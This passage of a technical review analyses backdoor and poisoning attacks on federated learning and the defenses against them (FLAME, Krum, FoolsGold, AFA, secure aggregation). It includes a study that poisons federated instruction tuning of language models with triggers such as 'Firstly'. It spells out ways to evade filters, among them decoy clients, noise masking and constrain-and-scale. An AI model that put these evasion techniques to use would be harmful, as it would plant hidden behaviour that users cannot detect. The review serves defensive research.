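A compromise is to divide the clients into groups and let the server see one sum per group. *CQSA* puts clients into random groups of four or five, changes the groups every round, and has the server compare the groups' sums. It computes the sums with entangled quantum particles, which become unreliable in large groups, but comparing group sums works just as well with ordinary secure aggregation.

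Suppose 20 clients each send 2, except for one attacker who sends 5. The sum is 43 instead of 40, a difference of 7.5%. If the clients are instead summed in groups of four, the attacker's group has a sum of 11 and the others have 8, a difference of 37.5%.

In practice, honest updates vary as well. If they vary independently with standard deviation $s$, and an attacker's update is off by $\delta$, then in the average of a group of $k$ clients the attacker's deviation shrinks to $\delta/k$, while the ordinary variation shrinks only to $s/\sqrt{k}$. The ratio between the two is

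$$\frac{\delta/k}{s/\sqrt{k}} = \frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{k}}$$

An attacker in a group of four is therefore half as conspicuous as one whose update the server sees directly, and an attacker in a group of 100 is one tenth as conspicuous. Summing updates in groups makes attackers easier to detect than a single sum of all updates does, but a careful attacker can still hide more easily than under FLAME.

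Grouping also lets a minority of malicious clients contaminate most groups. If a fraction $p$ of clients is malicious and the server forms groups at random, a group of $k$ has no malicious member with probability about $(1-p)^k$. With 20% malicious clients and groups of four, only 41% of groups are clean. A defense that needs most groups to be clean can tolerate about 16% malicious clients with groups of four and 13% with groups of five, whereas FLAME assumes only that fewer than half are malicious. Rejecting a group also discards its honest members' updates. *CQSA* acknowledges that it cannot identify the malicious client within a group. It does not simulate any of the filtering rules it proposes, so how well they would work on group sums remains unknown.

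*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) uses overlapping groups to identify individual malicious clients. As in private FLAME, each client splits its update between two servers. In the basic setup with ten clients, most groups have three members. One server measures how far each group's average is from the overall average, and each client's score is the sum of these distances for the groups it belongs to. A client whose groups keep deviating gets an unusual score, and the servers exclude it. The method kept accuracy high in tests with up to 30% malicious clients, but those clients flipped labels and reversed the direction of their updates. A backdoored update that stays close to the honest ones would be much harder to detect.

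How much privacy is lost depends on the size of the groups and how they overlap. In an experiment by Shrikanth and colleagues, an attacker recovered 100 of 128 sentences from the average of four clients' updates, so a server that sees sums over groups of four could do the same on that model. Changing the groups each round, as *CQSA* does, keeps the server from repeatedly seeing the same four clients together, but the server could still recover sentences from a single round.

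Herath and colleagues argue that their groups protect clients because the server has fewer equations than unknown updates and cannot solve for each one. But the server can still learn something about the updates. In their example, two groups of three clients have two members in common, so subtracting one group's sum from the other's gives the exact difference between the updates of the remaining two clients. If one of those clients tells the server its update, the server can calculate the other's.

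### When one protection is enough

Nguyen and colleagues say that typical federated learning has both adversaries, the malicious clients and the curious aggregator. This fits an app with millions of unknown users and a server they have little reason to trust. In other cases, a designer can reasonably leave out one of the protections.

If the clients trust the server, it can inspect their updates and run an ordinary backdoor defense. For example, a company's branches might train a model together to avoid moving large files, even though the head office is already allowed to see their data. But the clients still aren't protected from each other, because they all receive the global model. The server also has to keep the updates safe from hackers and delete them when it no longer needs them.

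If the organizers have vetted the clients, secure aggregation may be enough. As *Back to the Drawing Board* argues, model poisoning is unlikely among organizations such as banks. Data poisoning is harder to exclude by vetting, because an attacker may be able to influence an honest client's data. In the intrusion-detection experiment, even the honest gateways trained on an attacker's traffic.

Secure aggregation also needs enough clients to be useful. The Swedish pilot had only two. Secure aggregation would have hidden their individual updates from the server, but each client could have recovered the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum.

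Privacy protection is unnecessary if the training data are already public. Protection against backdoors matters less if the attacker has little to gain, as with a model that only suggests emoji. A defense must therefore provide both protections in open systems that handle private data on a server the clients don't trust, but not in all federated learning.

### Why adding the two separately can fail

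When a system does need both, filtering before secure aggregation exposes the updates, and filtering after it leaves only a sum to examine. A designer may try to avoid this by hiding the updates and revealing only what the filter needs, but that can be too much. Herath and colleagues found such a flaw in LSFL, an earlier system with two servers. Each client splits its update $w_i$ into $w_i + \epsilon_i$ for the first server and $w_i - \epsilon_i$ for the second, where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. The average of the two parts is exactly $w_i$. To help find outliers, the second server then sends the first a deviation for each client,

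$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_i - \epsilon_i) - \bar{w}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average model. This seems harmless, because the first server does not know $\bar{w}$. But suppose client 1 tells the first server that its second part was 4. The server has received $d_1 = -1$ and $d_2 = 2$. Subtracting them cancels $\bar{w}$, and twice the difference, plus 4, gives 10, which is client 2's second part. The server already has client 2's first part, say 2, so the update is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6. It can do the same for everyone else. The splitting was sound by itself, but the messages for the filter allowed a single dishonest client to expose every update.

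Egger and Bitar designed their filter and privacy protection together, but their server still learns the distances between clients' updates. These distances can show which clients have similar data, though they do not reveal the updates. Each client's communication grows with the square of the number of clients. Egger and Bitar also assume that no client colludes with the server, so their guarantee does not cover the kind of collusion that broke LSFL.

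## Why should a defense not assume how the clients' data are distributed?

A server that can compare updates, either directly or through a protocol like Egger and Bitar's, still needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Four influential rules proposed between 2016 and 2019 each rely on an assumption about how similar honest clients are. A defender who cannot see the clients' data cannot check that assumption.

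### Krum and Auror: keep the updates that agree

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced Krum, which uses a single client's update in each round and ignores the rest. They wanted a rule that could withstand "Byzantine" participants, which may send anything. A plain average fails against even one, because an attacker who knows the other updates can choose its own to produce any average. Picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others fails against two attackers. One sends a faraway update that shifts the center of the whole set, and the other sends an update at that center, which the rule then picks.

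Krum avoids this by looking only at each update's nearest neighbors. With $n$ clients, of which at most $k$ are malicious, the score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|U_i - U_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-k-2$ updates closest to $U_i$. Krum selects the update with the lowest score.

Suppose there are seven clients, two of them malicious, so Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbors. If the honest updates are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and both attackers send 9, then 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 tie for the lowest score (0.06) and Krum selects one of them. Now suppose the honest clients have very different data and send 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, while both attackers send 5. An attacker's three nearest neighbors are the other attacker, 4 and 6, for a score of 2. The best honest score is 6, so Krum selects the attackers' update because the malicious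 updates are closer to each other than the honest ones are.

Blanchard and colleagues' proof rules out the second case by assuming that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centered on the true gradient. The proof also requires the updates' typical distance from that gradient to be less than the gradient's length divided by a factor that depends on $n$ and $k$. This factor is 6 for ten clients with two attackers and about 36 for 100 clients with 20. Training on larger batches reduces random variation, but it does not remove differences that come from clients having different data.

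*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) also relies on agreement, but it sorts clients into groups. For each number that the clients submit, Auror splits the values into clusters and marks the number as informative if the distance between the cluster centers exceeds a threshold. It then clusters the clients by their informative numbers and treats the largest cluster as honest and the others as suspicious. In tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, with 10% to 30% of users malicious, Auror detected all the malicious users and the model lost at most 3% of its accuracy.

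Auror relies on honest users' numbers having similar distributions. If 70 people type in one language and 30 in another, the clusters may reflect language, and Auror would then flag the 30 as suspicious. The right threshold also depends on the distribution of the training data, which the server cannot access.

### FoolsGold: penalize the updates that agree

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) assumed the opposite, that honest clients send different updates because each has its own data. Sybils, which are fake clients that one attacker registers in large numbers, send similar updates because they pursue the same goal. The paper's defense, FoolsGold, therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar.

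FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. A client's initial weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, each gets 0.05, while an honest client whose highest similarity is 0.1 gets 0.9. FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes them toward 0 or 1, so the sybils in this example end up with 0. Another step reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.

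FoolsGold does not need an honest majority. In one test, it prevented an attack by 990 sybils on a federation of ten honest clients, each with images of a single digit. It does worst against a lone attacker, because no accomplice is sending similar updates. Attackers can also make their updates look different on purpose. If two sybils want to send $a$, one can send $a + z$ and the other $a - z$, where $z$ is random noise. The two updates no longer look alike but still add up to $2a$.

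Fung and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. When the honest clients' data differed from one another, Multi-Krum removed honest clients and kept the sybils, as in the example with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

The corresponding risk for FoolsGold is that honest clients with iid data will look like sybils. Fung and colleagues found little sign of this in their own tests, which varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete. The attack success rate stayed below 1% on both digits and faces. Even with iid data, the random choice of training examples made honest clients' updates differ from one another more than the updates of sybils who all mislabeled the same class.

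### AFA: compare each update with the average

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) proposed Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA). The server averages the clients' models and measures each one's cosine similarity to the average. It then compares the mean of these similarities with their median to decide which side to search for outliers. If the mean is lower, AFA discards clients whose similarity is more than two standard deviations below the median; otherwise, it discards those more than two standard deviations above it. An unusually high similarity is suspicious because a malicious model with very large weights can pull the average toward itself. AFA repeats the process with the remaining clients, using a looser threshold each time, until it finds no more outliers.

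AFA also keeps a record of each client's behavior and can block a client permanently after as few as five rounds.

In its review of earlier work, FLAME groups AFA with FoolsGold as a defense that assumes non-iid data, but in discussing its experiments, it attributes AFA's success on CIFAR-10 to the clients' data being iid. The second account fits AFA's design better, because Muñoz-González and colleagues list clients "whose shards differ from the data of the majority" among those that AFA should detect, and they divided the data among clients at random in their tests.

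### The four defenses on three kinds of data

Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented all four defenses and tested them against constrain-and-scale, an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker trains a model on poisoned data, with a penalty for moving far from the last global model, then scales the update to just under the distance at which a detector would reject it. The table gives the attack success rate and then the main-task accuracy on each dataset, in percent.

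| Defense | Attack success, Reddit text | Attack success, CIFAR-10 images | Attack success, IoT traffic | Accuracy, Reddit text | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy, IoT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.3 | 91.9 | 99.8 |
| FoolsGold | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 52.3 | 99.2 |
| AFA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 22.4 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Krum | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 56.7 | 84.0 |
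| Auror | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 96.6 |
| Fixed clipping and noise | 14.0 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| No defense | 100.0 | 81.9 | 100.0 | 22.6 | 89.8 | 100.0 |
| No attack | – | – | – | 22.7 | 92.2 | 100.0 |

FoolsGold stopped the backdoor only on the Reddit data. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Reddit users write about different things, so honest updates are far apart, while the poisoned ones are close together because they all carry the same backdoor. AFA stopped it only on CIFAR-10, where each client had a random set of images. A defender choosing between them would have to know how the clients' data were distributed, and both failed on the IoT traffic.

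The data assumption does not explain every failure. Krum and Auror should do well on randomly distributed images, but the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% against either defense. The attack is probably part of the reason, because Krum's proof limits how far its choice can be from the true gradient, and constrain-and-scale is designed to plant a backdoor without going far. Krum can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. In Muñoz-González and colleagues' tests with ten honest clients and randomly divided CIFAR-10 images, Multi-Krum had an error rate of 53%, compared with 30% for ordinary averaging.

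FoolsGold's result on CIFAR-10 also conflicts with the success that Fung and colleagues reported on iid data. They used different images and excluded attackers who scale their updates, so the attack may account for the difference. Reimplementation may also have contributed.

The defense with fixed clipping and noise does not compare clients with each other, so it needs no assumption about how similar they are. It reduced the attack success rate on all three datasets, but it also reduced accuracy considerably.

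### How removing honest updates strengthens an attack

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time with no defense and 100% of the time with Krum, Auror or FoolsGold. A filter can make an attack stronger by removing honest updates that would have diluted the poisoned ones.

Nguyen and colleagues report what fraction of the rejected clients were malicious and what fraction of the accepted ones were honest. On Reddit, where 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, these figures imply that AFA rejected ten clients, all of them honest, which raised the malicious share of accepted clients from 10% to 11%. Krum accepted only one client, which was malicious, so the share rose to 100%. That client's update, which would have been one of a hundred in a plain average, became the entire change to the global model.

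A filter lowers the share of malicious clients only if attackers are more common among the clients it rejects than among all clients. It can meet this requirement even when most of the clients it rejects are honest. On the Reddit dataset, FLAME's filter rejected 45 of 100 clients, including all ten attackers and 35 of the 90 honest clients. Attackers therefore made up 22% of the rejected clients, compared with 10% of all clients.

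### FLAME on increasingly uneven data

Nguyen and colleagues also tested FLAME on the ten groups of CIFAR-10 clients, making their data more and more non-iid. In very non-iid cases, FLAME's filter missed poisoned updates, but the attack success rate stayed at 0% because the later clipping and noise steps removed what the filter had let through. Main-task accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. The earlier FLGUARD paper had reported that the filter's performance did not change in this test.

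The filter likely performs poorly here because the honest majority is split into small clusters. With 100 clients in ten equal groups, each trained mainly on a different class, a cluster of more than half the clients must include at least six groups.

The result is encouraging for FLAME as a whole, but Nguyen and colleagues measured it in only one round, when the model had nearly finished training. Honest updates are short by then, so FLAME's clipping bound, which is the median update length, is tight. Early rounds could be harder to defend because updates are longer and more varied. We also can't tell from a single round whether a model trained under FLAME from the beginning would learn all ten classes equally well.

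### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Any filter based only on updates has to make assumptions, because an honest client and a malicious one can send the same update. Suppose a phone user in a small town often writes that the best place to eat is Rosa's, a local diner. An attacker who wants the keyboard to advertise Rosa's to everyone could train on the same sentences. If both phones start from the same global model and use the same training settings, they produce identical updates, so the filter must keep both or reject both.

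Identical updates have identical effects whatever the sender's motives, but the server still has to decide whether those effects are desirable, and the update does not contain that information. For example, in intrusion detection, one gateway may report a strange pattern of traffic as normal. The pattern may come from an unusual but harmless device or from malware, and someone has to check evidence other than the update to find out which.

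Defenses like FLAME assume that most clients are honest, but siding with the majority can exclude honest clients whose data are unusual. Suppose 80 of 100 clients send an update of 0, the other 20 send 1, and the server knows that at most 20 are malicious. If the 20 who sent 1 are the attackers, the average of the honest updates is 0. If they are honest clients with unusual data, and 20 of the other 80 are attackers, the honest average is 20/80, or 0.25. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so if it always follows the majority and outputs 0, it will sometimes ignore a quarter of the honest clients.

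The harm to these clients depends on whether a filter rejects them repeatedly. If FLAME rejected a different set of 35 honest Reddit users in each round, the model would still learn from all of them over time. But a client whose data are always unusual is likely to fall outside the majority repeatedly. The model then learns little from that client and may work poorly for similar people, although its overall accuracy barely changes. AFA can make the exclusion permanent. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested it with some clients that had noisy data but no malicious intent, and on three of the four datasets AFA blocked all of the noisy clients.

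FLAME's filter needs an honest majority whose updates form one dense group. Suppose 30 honest clients send updates pointing at 0°, another 30 honest clients point at 60°, and 40 attackers point at 20°. The tightest group containing more than half of the clients consists of the first 30 and the attackers. A filter that keeps this group raises the malicious share from 40% to 57%, and only clipping and noise remain to limit the attack. FLAME doesn't require a particular distribution, such as iid data, but its filter works best when most honest updates are closer to each other than to the poisoned ones. Nguyen and colleagues' statement that FLAME "does not make any assumption about the data distribution" is therefore only loosely true.

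### How diversity limits robustness

Egger and Bitar use a definition of robustness that makes the role of diversity explicit. Let $R$ be the result of an aggregation rule, and let $H$ be any set of $n-k$ clients, which could be the honest ones. If $\bar{U}_H$ is the average of their updates, the rule is robust with constant $\kappa$ when

$$\|R - \bar{U}_H\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|U_i - \bar{U}_H\|^2$$

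The left side is the squared error, and the sum on the right, divided by the number of clients, is the spread of the honest updates. If all honest updates are identical, the rule must return that update. The definition permits a larger error as the honest updates differ more.

The example with 80 zeros and 20 ones shows how small $\kappa$ can be. If the 20 are attackers, the honest updates have no spread, so a robust rule must answer 0. If the 20 are honest, the same answer has a squared error of 0.25², or 0.0625, while the spread is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The constant must therefore be at least one third. The same calculation with $k$ attackers among $n$ clients gives

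$$\kappa \ge \frac{k}{n-2k}$$

No rule can do better. The minimum is 2 when 40 of 100 clients are attackers, and it grows without limit as the share of attackers approaches one half.

Krum is well above the minimum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly modified version of Krum is robust with

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{k}{n-2k}\right)$$

which comes to 8 for 20 attackers among 100 clients. The squared error could then be as much as eight times the spread of the honest updates.

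*Fixing by Mixing* also offers a remedy called nearest-neighbor mixing, which Egger and Bitar build into their private protocol. Before applying a rule such as Krum, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-k$ nearest neighbors, including itself. This brings the honest updates closer together, so that selecting one of them loses less of what the others have learned. For a distance-based rule with constant $\kappa$, Egger and Bitar give the new constant as

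$$\frac{8k}{n-k}(\kappa + 1)$$

With 5 attackers among 100 clients, mixing lowers the guaranteed constant for Krum from about 6.3 to 3.1. With 20 attackers, mixing makes the constant worse, raising it from 8 to 18. These are worst-case guarantees, and mixing may help in practice even where the guarantee does not improve. In Egger and Bitar's experiments with label flipping, mixing made training considerably more robust.

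All of these limits concern the distance between the result and the average of the honest updates. A model can be close to that average and still have a backdoor, as constrain-and-scale demonstrates. But when the honest updates vary widely, a poisoned update can be further from the average without standing out.

### When the majority carries the poison

Even when most clients are honest, most of their updates may not be clean. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies federated instruction tuning, in which clients train a language model on examples of requests and good answers. Clients often take these examples from public or crowdsourced collections, where an attacker can plant poisoned ones. Every client in the study honestly follows the protocol, but some unknowingly have poisoned examples in their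 data.

Zhao and colleagues used ten clients, two language models with 7 billion parameters each, and two sets of factual questions. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string of letters. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned and scattered across the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%. Poisoning 2% of the examples was enough for a success rate above 70%, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

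With the poisoned data rate held at 10%, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when one client in ten had poisoned data and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. Zhao and colleagues tested three defenses, including Krum and FreqFed, which looks for poisoned updates by analyzing their frequency components. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate near 0 as long as fewer than half the clients were affected, but all three defenses failed once more than half were.

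Two of the three defenses tested worked well while most clients were clean, so the abstract is too broad in calling existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. The experiments also used mostly iid data, which favors Krum. They still show that an attacker can get around the honest-majority assumption without controlling any clients. If a popular public dataset is poisoned, most clients may train on it, and the clean clients become the outliers. Zhao and colleagues did not test FLAME, but it also treats the majority as normal.

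## What changes when several backdoors are injected at once?

A defense that sorts clients into two groups and discards the smaller one can work if all the malicious clients plant the same backdoor. If they plant different backdoors, their updates differ from one another, and two groups may be too few to separate all the malicious updates from the honest ones.

### Different attacks with similar names

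Researchers use the terms "multi-backdoor", "multi-target", "multi-label" and "distributed" for several arrangements of malicious clients, and a defense that stops one arrangement may fail against another.

A single attacker can divide its clients into groups that plant different backdoors. *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with three compromised devices, each with its own trigger and target class. One attacker controls all three, as it might after infecting them with the same malware.

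An attacker can also have each client plant several backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained one malicious client on ten trigger sentences at once, until its model gave the attacker's answer at least 95% of the time for each sentence. Injecting this model in a single round worked about as well as injecting one trained on a single sentence. However, the extra backdoors took longer to train and gave the update a larger norm, so norm clipping would shrink it more. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) had colluding clients plant ten backdoors in an image classifier, one for each class in CIFAR-10. The attack success rate varied by class, and the highest was close to 95%. Clients that all plant the same ten backdoors can still send similar updates, so the attack need not create extra groups for a filter to separate.

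*Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who have different targets, share no data or plans, and do not know that the others exist. Their updates may look to the aggregator like those from one attacker's groups of clients, but nobody makes sure that the backdoors can coexist.

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, several clients inject a single backdoor. Each trains on one piece of a larger pattern, such as one of four small bars in the corner of an image, and all use the same target label. The attacker activates the backdoor by putting the whole pattern on an input. When Nguyen and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced its success rate from 93.8% to 3.2%. Because the malicious clients all had the same goal, this result is not evidence about multi-backdoor attacks.

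### Why a fixed number of clusters fails

An attacker needs only one backdoor to defeat a filter that sorts clients into two clusters. In an example from FLGUARD, 20 clients train on a backdoor and five others send random models as decoys. The filter isolates the five decoys and leaves the 20 backdoored models with the honest ones.

This happens because a clustering method separates whatever is furthest apart. K-means, a common method, chooses clusters that minimize the total squared distance between the points and the centers of their clusters. If two tight groups of $a$ and $b$ clients are a distance $d$ apart, putting them in the same cluster adds

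$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,d^2$$

to that total. Suppose 75 honest clients send 0, the 20 backdoored clients send 1 and the five decoys send 10. Putting the honest and backdoored clients together adds about 15.8, while putting the backdoored clients and the decoys together adds 324. Putting the decoys with the honest clients adds even more. K-means therefore makes one cluster of five decoys and another of everyone else. The filter discards the decoys, and 21% of the clients it keeps are malicious.

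Without the decoys, the two clusters would have separated the honest clients from the backdoored ones. The attacker sacrifices the five decoy clients to keep the 20 backdoored clients from being excluded. In this example, the decoys only need to be about three times as far from the honest clients as the backdoored models are.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue against using any fixed number of clusters. Suppose the filter uses $c$ clusters and the attacker injects at least $c$ different backdoors. The backdoored models and the honest ones then form at least $c+1$ groups, so at least two groups must share a cluster. They conclude that the attacker can "likely" get at least one backdoored model into a cluster with honest ones.

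A filter that sorts three groups of clients into two clusters will likely fail, but it can work if the two groups that share a cluster are both malicious. For example, if the honest clients send 0 and two equally large backdoor groups send 9 and 10, k-means puts the backdoor groups in one cluster and the honest clients in the other, so the filter works perfectly.

With $b$ backdoors, there are $2^b - 1$ ways to divide the $b+1$ groups between two clusters, and only one of them puts the honest clients in a cluster of their own. That is one in three for two backdoors and one in 255 for eight. The divisions are not equally likely, since backdoored models may share something that sets them apart from honest ones. But an attacker who knows the filter can choose models that lead to a bad division, as in the decoy example. The conclusion seems right for a capable attacker, although the pigeonhole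 principle does not prove it.

The decoy example also shows that the argument should count groups rather than backdoors. The argument requires at least two backdoors, and this attack has only one, but the decoys supply the extra group.

Using more clusters does not solve the problem, because an attacker with enough clients can form more groups, and the extra clusters may split up honest clients whose data differ. FLAME uses density-based clustering, which finds regions where many updates lie close together and does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

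FoolsGold has no fixed number of clusters, but it penalizes clients for sending similar updates, and malicious clients with different backdoors may send dissimilar ones. When Li and colleagues tested it against three independent attackers on CIFAR-10, a basic attack had an average success rate of 32.5%, compared with 31.9% without a defense.

### FLAME against up to eight backdoors

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on the intrusion detector with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each backdoor was meant to make the detector accept traffic from a different type of Mirai attack. The researchers tried one, two, four and eight backdoors and divided the malicious clients equally among them, so that 40, 20, 10 or 5 clients planted each one. The attack success rate was 0% in every case, including one with no backdoors.

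Nguyen and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 95.2% for the filter. The term usually means the fraction of malicious clients that a detector catches, but they use it for the fraction of rejected clients that were malicious, which statisticians call precision. They also report that every client the filter accepted was honest, so it must have rejected all 40 malicious clients, a true positive rate of 100% in the usual sense. A precision of 95.2% then implies 42 rejections, including two honest clients. The 95.2% cannot apply to the case with no backdoors, because that case had no malicious clients.

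The precision of 95.2% is high partly because there were so many attackers. In the main experiment on the same kind of traffic, FLAME's precision was only 59.5%, although every client it accepted was again honest. The figures for Krum in that experiment imply that 25 of 100 clients were malicious. FLAME's filter must therefore have rejected 42 clients there too, 17 of them honest. The higher precision does not mean that the filter is better at recognizing attackers who use several backdoors.

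Adding backdoors also does not make this test steadily harder. More backdoors give the attacker more ways to confuse the filter, but they also divide the 40 malicious clients into smaller groups, so each backdoor has less weight behind it. In a plain average, five clients planting a backdoor have 5% of the weight, compared with 40% if all the malicious clients plant the same one. Nguyen and colleagues give results only with the defense in place, so it is unclear whether five clients could have planted a backdoor without it.

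The backdoors in this test were also similar in that they all made the detector answer "normal", though their triggers differed. Backdoors that lead to different answers may produce more varied updates, which would give the filter more separate groups to handle.

In a second test, each of the 40 malicious clients planted four backdoors, and FLAME again stopped them all. Both tests used only IoT traffic, so they are weak evidence of how FLAME would handle several backdoors at once in an image classifier or a word predictor, which have many more weights.

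### Do the backdoors weaken each other?

Liu and colleagues found that backdoors interfered strongly with each other when three clients planted them with different triggers and target classes and did not coordinate their training. On CIFAR-10, one backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, while the other two worked 7% and 4% of the time. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of German traffic signs, the other two worked 0% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that only the most recent backdoor survived.

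When the clients coordinated, all three backdoors had success rates above 91% on all three datasets with the same number of poisoned examples. Over three further runs, the weakest backdoor still averaged an 80% success rate. Interference between backdoors is therefore not a dependable defense against a single attacker who controls all the malicious clients.

Liu and colleagues attribute the interference to updates that pull the model in conflicting directions. In the classifier's last layer, the cosine distances between the uncoordinated updates were 1.04, 1.11 and 1.17, so the angles between them were only slightly more than 90 degrees. At the largest of these distances, one update cancels about 17% of another of the same length, which seems too little to explain a drop to 0%. Timing may also have contributed, because the clients attacked in different rounds and enlarged their updates, so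 a later attack could overwrite much of an earlier one. The experiment may therefore be less informative about backdoors that are averaged in the same round.

On CIFAR-100, the coordinated attack also reduced main-task accuracy to 53%, compared with about 72% for an unattacked model. An aggregator with some ordinary test images would notice this loss, but on the traffic signs, accuracy fell by only about one point.

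Li and colleagues tested three attackers who did not cooperate. They compared a basic attack with four published improvements and their own attack, Mirage. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 without a defense and with FLAME. "Mean" is the three attackers' average attack success rate in percent, and "gap" is the difference between their highest and lowest rates in percentage points.

| Attack | Mean, no defense | Gap, no defense | Mean, FLAME | Gap, FLAME |
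|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 31.9 | 87.7 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| PGD | 31.3 | 92.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| Neurotoxin | 53.0 | 90.3 | 41.0 | 94.0 |
| Chameleon | 39.7 | 80.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| A3FL | 99.5 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 60.2 |
| Mirage | 99.5 | 0.3 | 95.9 | 2.4 |

With the older attacks, one attacker could succeed much more often than the average. For the basic attack, a mean of 31.9% and a gap of 87.7 points imply that one attacker succeeded about 90% of the time and the other two about 3%, so the model still had a working backdoor. Neurotoxin's mean of 41% under FLAME likewise includes an attacker who succeeded at least 94% of the time. A test with several backdoors should therefore report the success rate of each one, or at least the highest.

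According to Li and colleagues, the older attacks interfere with each other because they tend to use the same parts of the network for different answers. A3FL and Mirage largely avoid this. Without a defense, Mirage's mean success rate was 99.1% with one attacker and 98.5% with five, each with a different target. Each backdoor came from a single client in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that backdoors need not weaken each other.

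FLAME failed to stop A3FL and Mirage on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs, and their mean success rates on the last two were between 91% and 99%. This is probably because the malicious updates were hard to stop individually, not because there were several backdoors. The server selected ten of 100 clients in each round, and only three of the 100 were malicious. At least two of those three would have been in the same round only about 2.6% of the time, or in two or three of the attack's 100 rounds. FLAME's filter therefore usually faced at most one attacker and could not have run out of clusters.

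A model can collect several backdoors over time even if the aggregator almost never receives two in the same round. FLAME's test with eight backdoors covers the opposite situation, in which many malicious clients with different backdoors take part in the same round. A defense needs to handle both situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

Lian and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure interference against a baseline in which the same attackers all share a single target. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a low success rate comes from conflict between backdoors or from having too few clients behind each one. They also write that none of the defenses they list for this problem was designed for several coordinated targets. This seems unfair to FLAME, which is on their list, because Nguyen and colleagues gave multi-backdoor attacks as a main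 reason for developing it.

### One trigger split among several clients

Researchers have described DBA, which splits the trigger among several attackers, as stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an ordinary backdoor. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found that none had isolated the effect of splitting the trigger. The original DBA experiments compared four attackers who each had a piece of the trigger with one attacker who had all of it. Four attackers also send more malicious updates, so the comparison cannot show which difference made the attack stronger.

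Lian and colleagues separated the two effects in 875 training runs. They compared one attacker using the full trigger, four attackers all using the full trigger, and four attackers each using one piece. The clients, their data and the order in which the server selected them stayed the same.

Adding attackers increased the attack success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. The largest increases came from using 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers had a much smaller effect, between −16.5 and +18.5 points, when both versions were trained with the same opportunity for tuning. The reported advantage of DBA therefore comes mainly from having more attackers.

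A partial replication of DBA's experiment shows how the confusion arose. Four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, injected their updates one after another. After 100 clean rounds, their success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had injected once, which matches the original claim. But the success rate of four attackers with the full trigger was 22.8 points higher than that single attacker's, and one attacker who injected four times was only 6.1 points below those four.

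Splitting the trigger can still help. The split trigger did worse than the full one on CIFAR-10 when its pieces were close together, as in the original attack, but it did 16.6 points better after 100 clean rounds when they were in the four corners of the image. Lian and colleagues tested only small patches on images, so the findings may not carry over to triggers in text or network traffic. They also ran each setting only five times and added the corner experiments after seeing their main results.

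Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. No model in the study that trained on four separate pieces needed all four for the backdoor to work. The best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models whose attackers had trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time. The attack therefore leaves several partly working triggers for the same target.

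Testing only the full trigger can be misleading when pieces of it also work alone. An attacker may need just one small mark on an image, and a check for the complete pattern could miss it. A repair might also remove the model's response to the full trigger but leave a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues tested for this in image classifiers after three kinds of repair, and found that whenever a repair disabled the full trigger, it also disabled the individual pieces.

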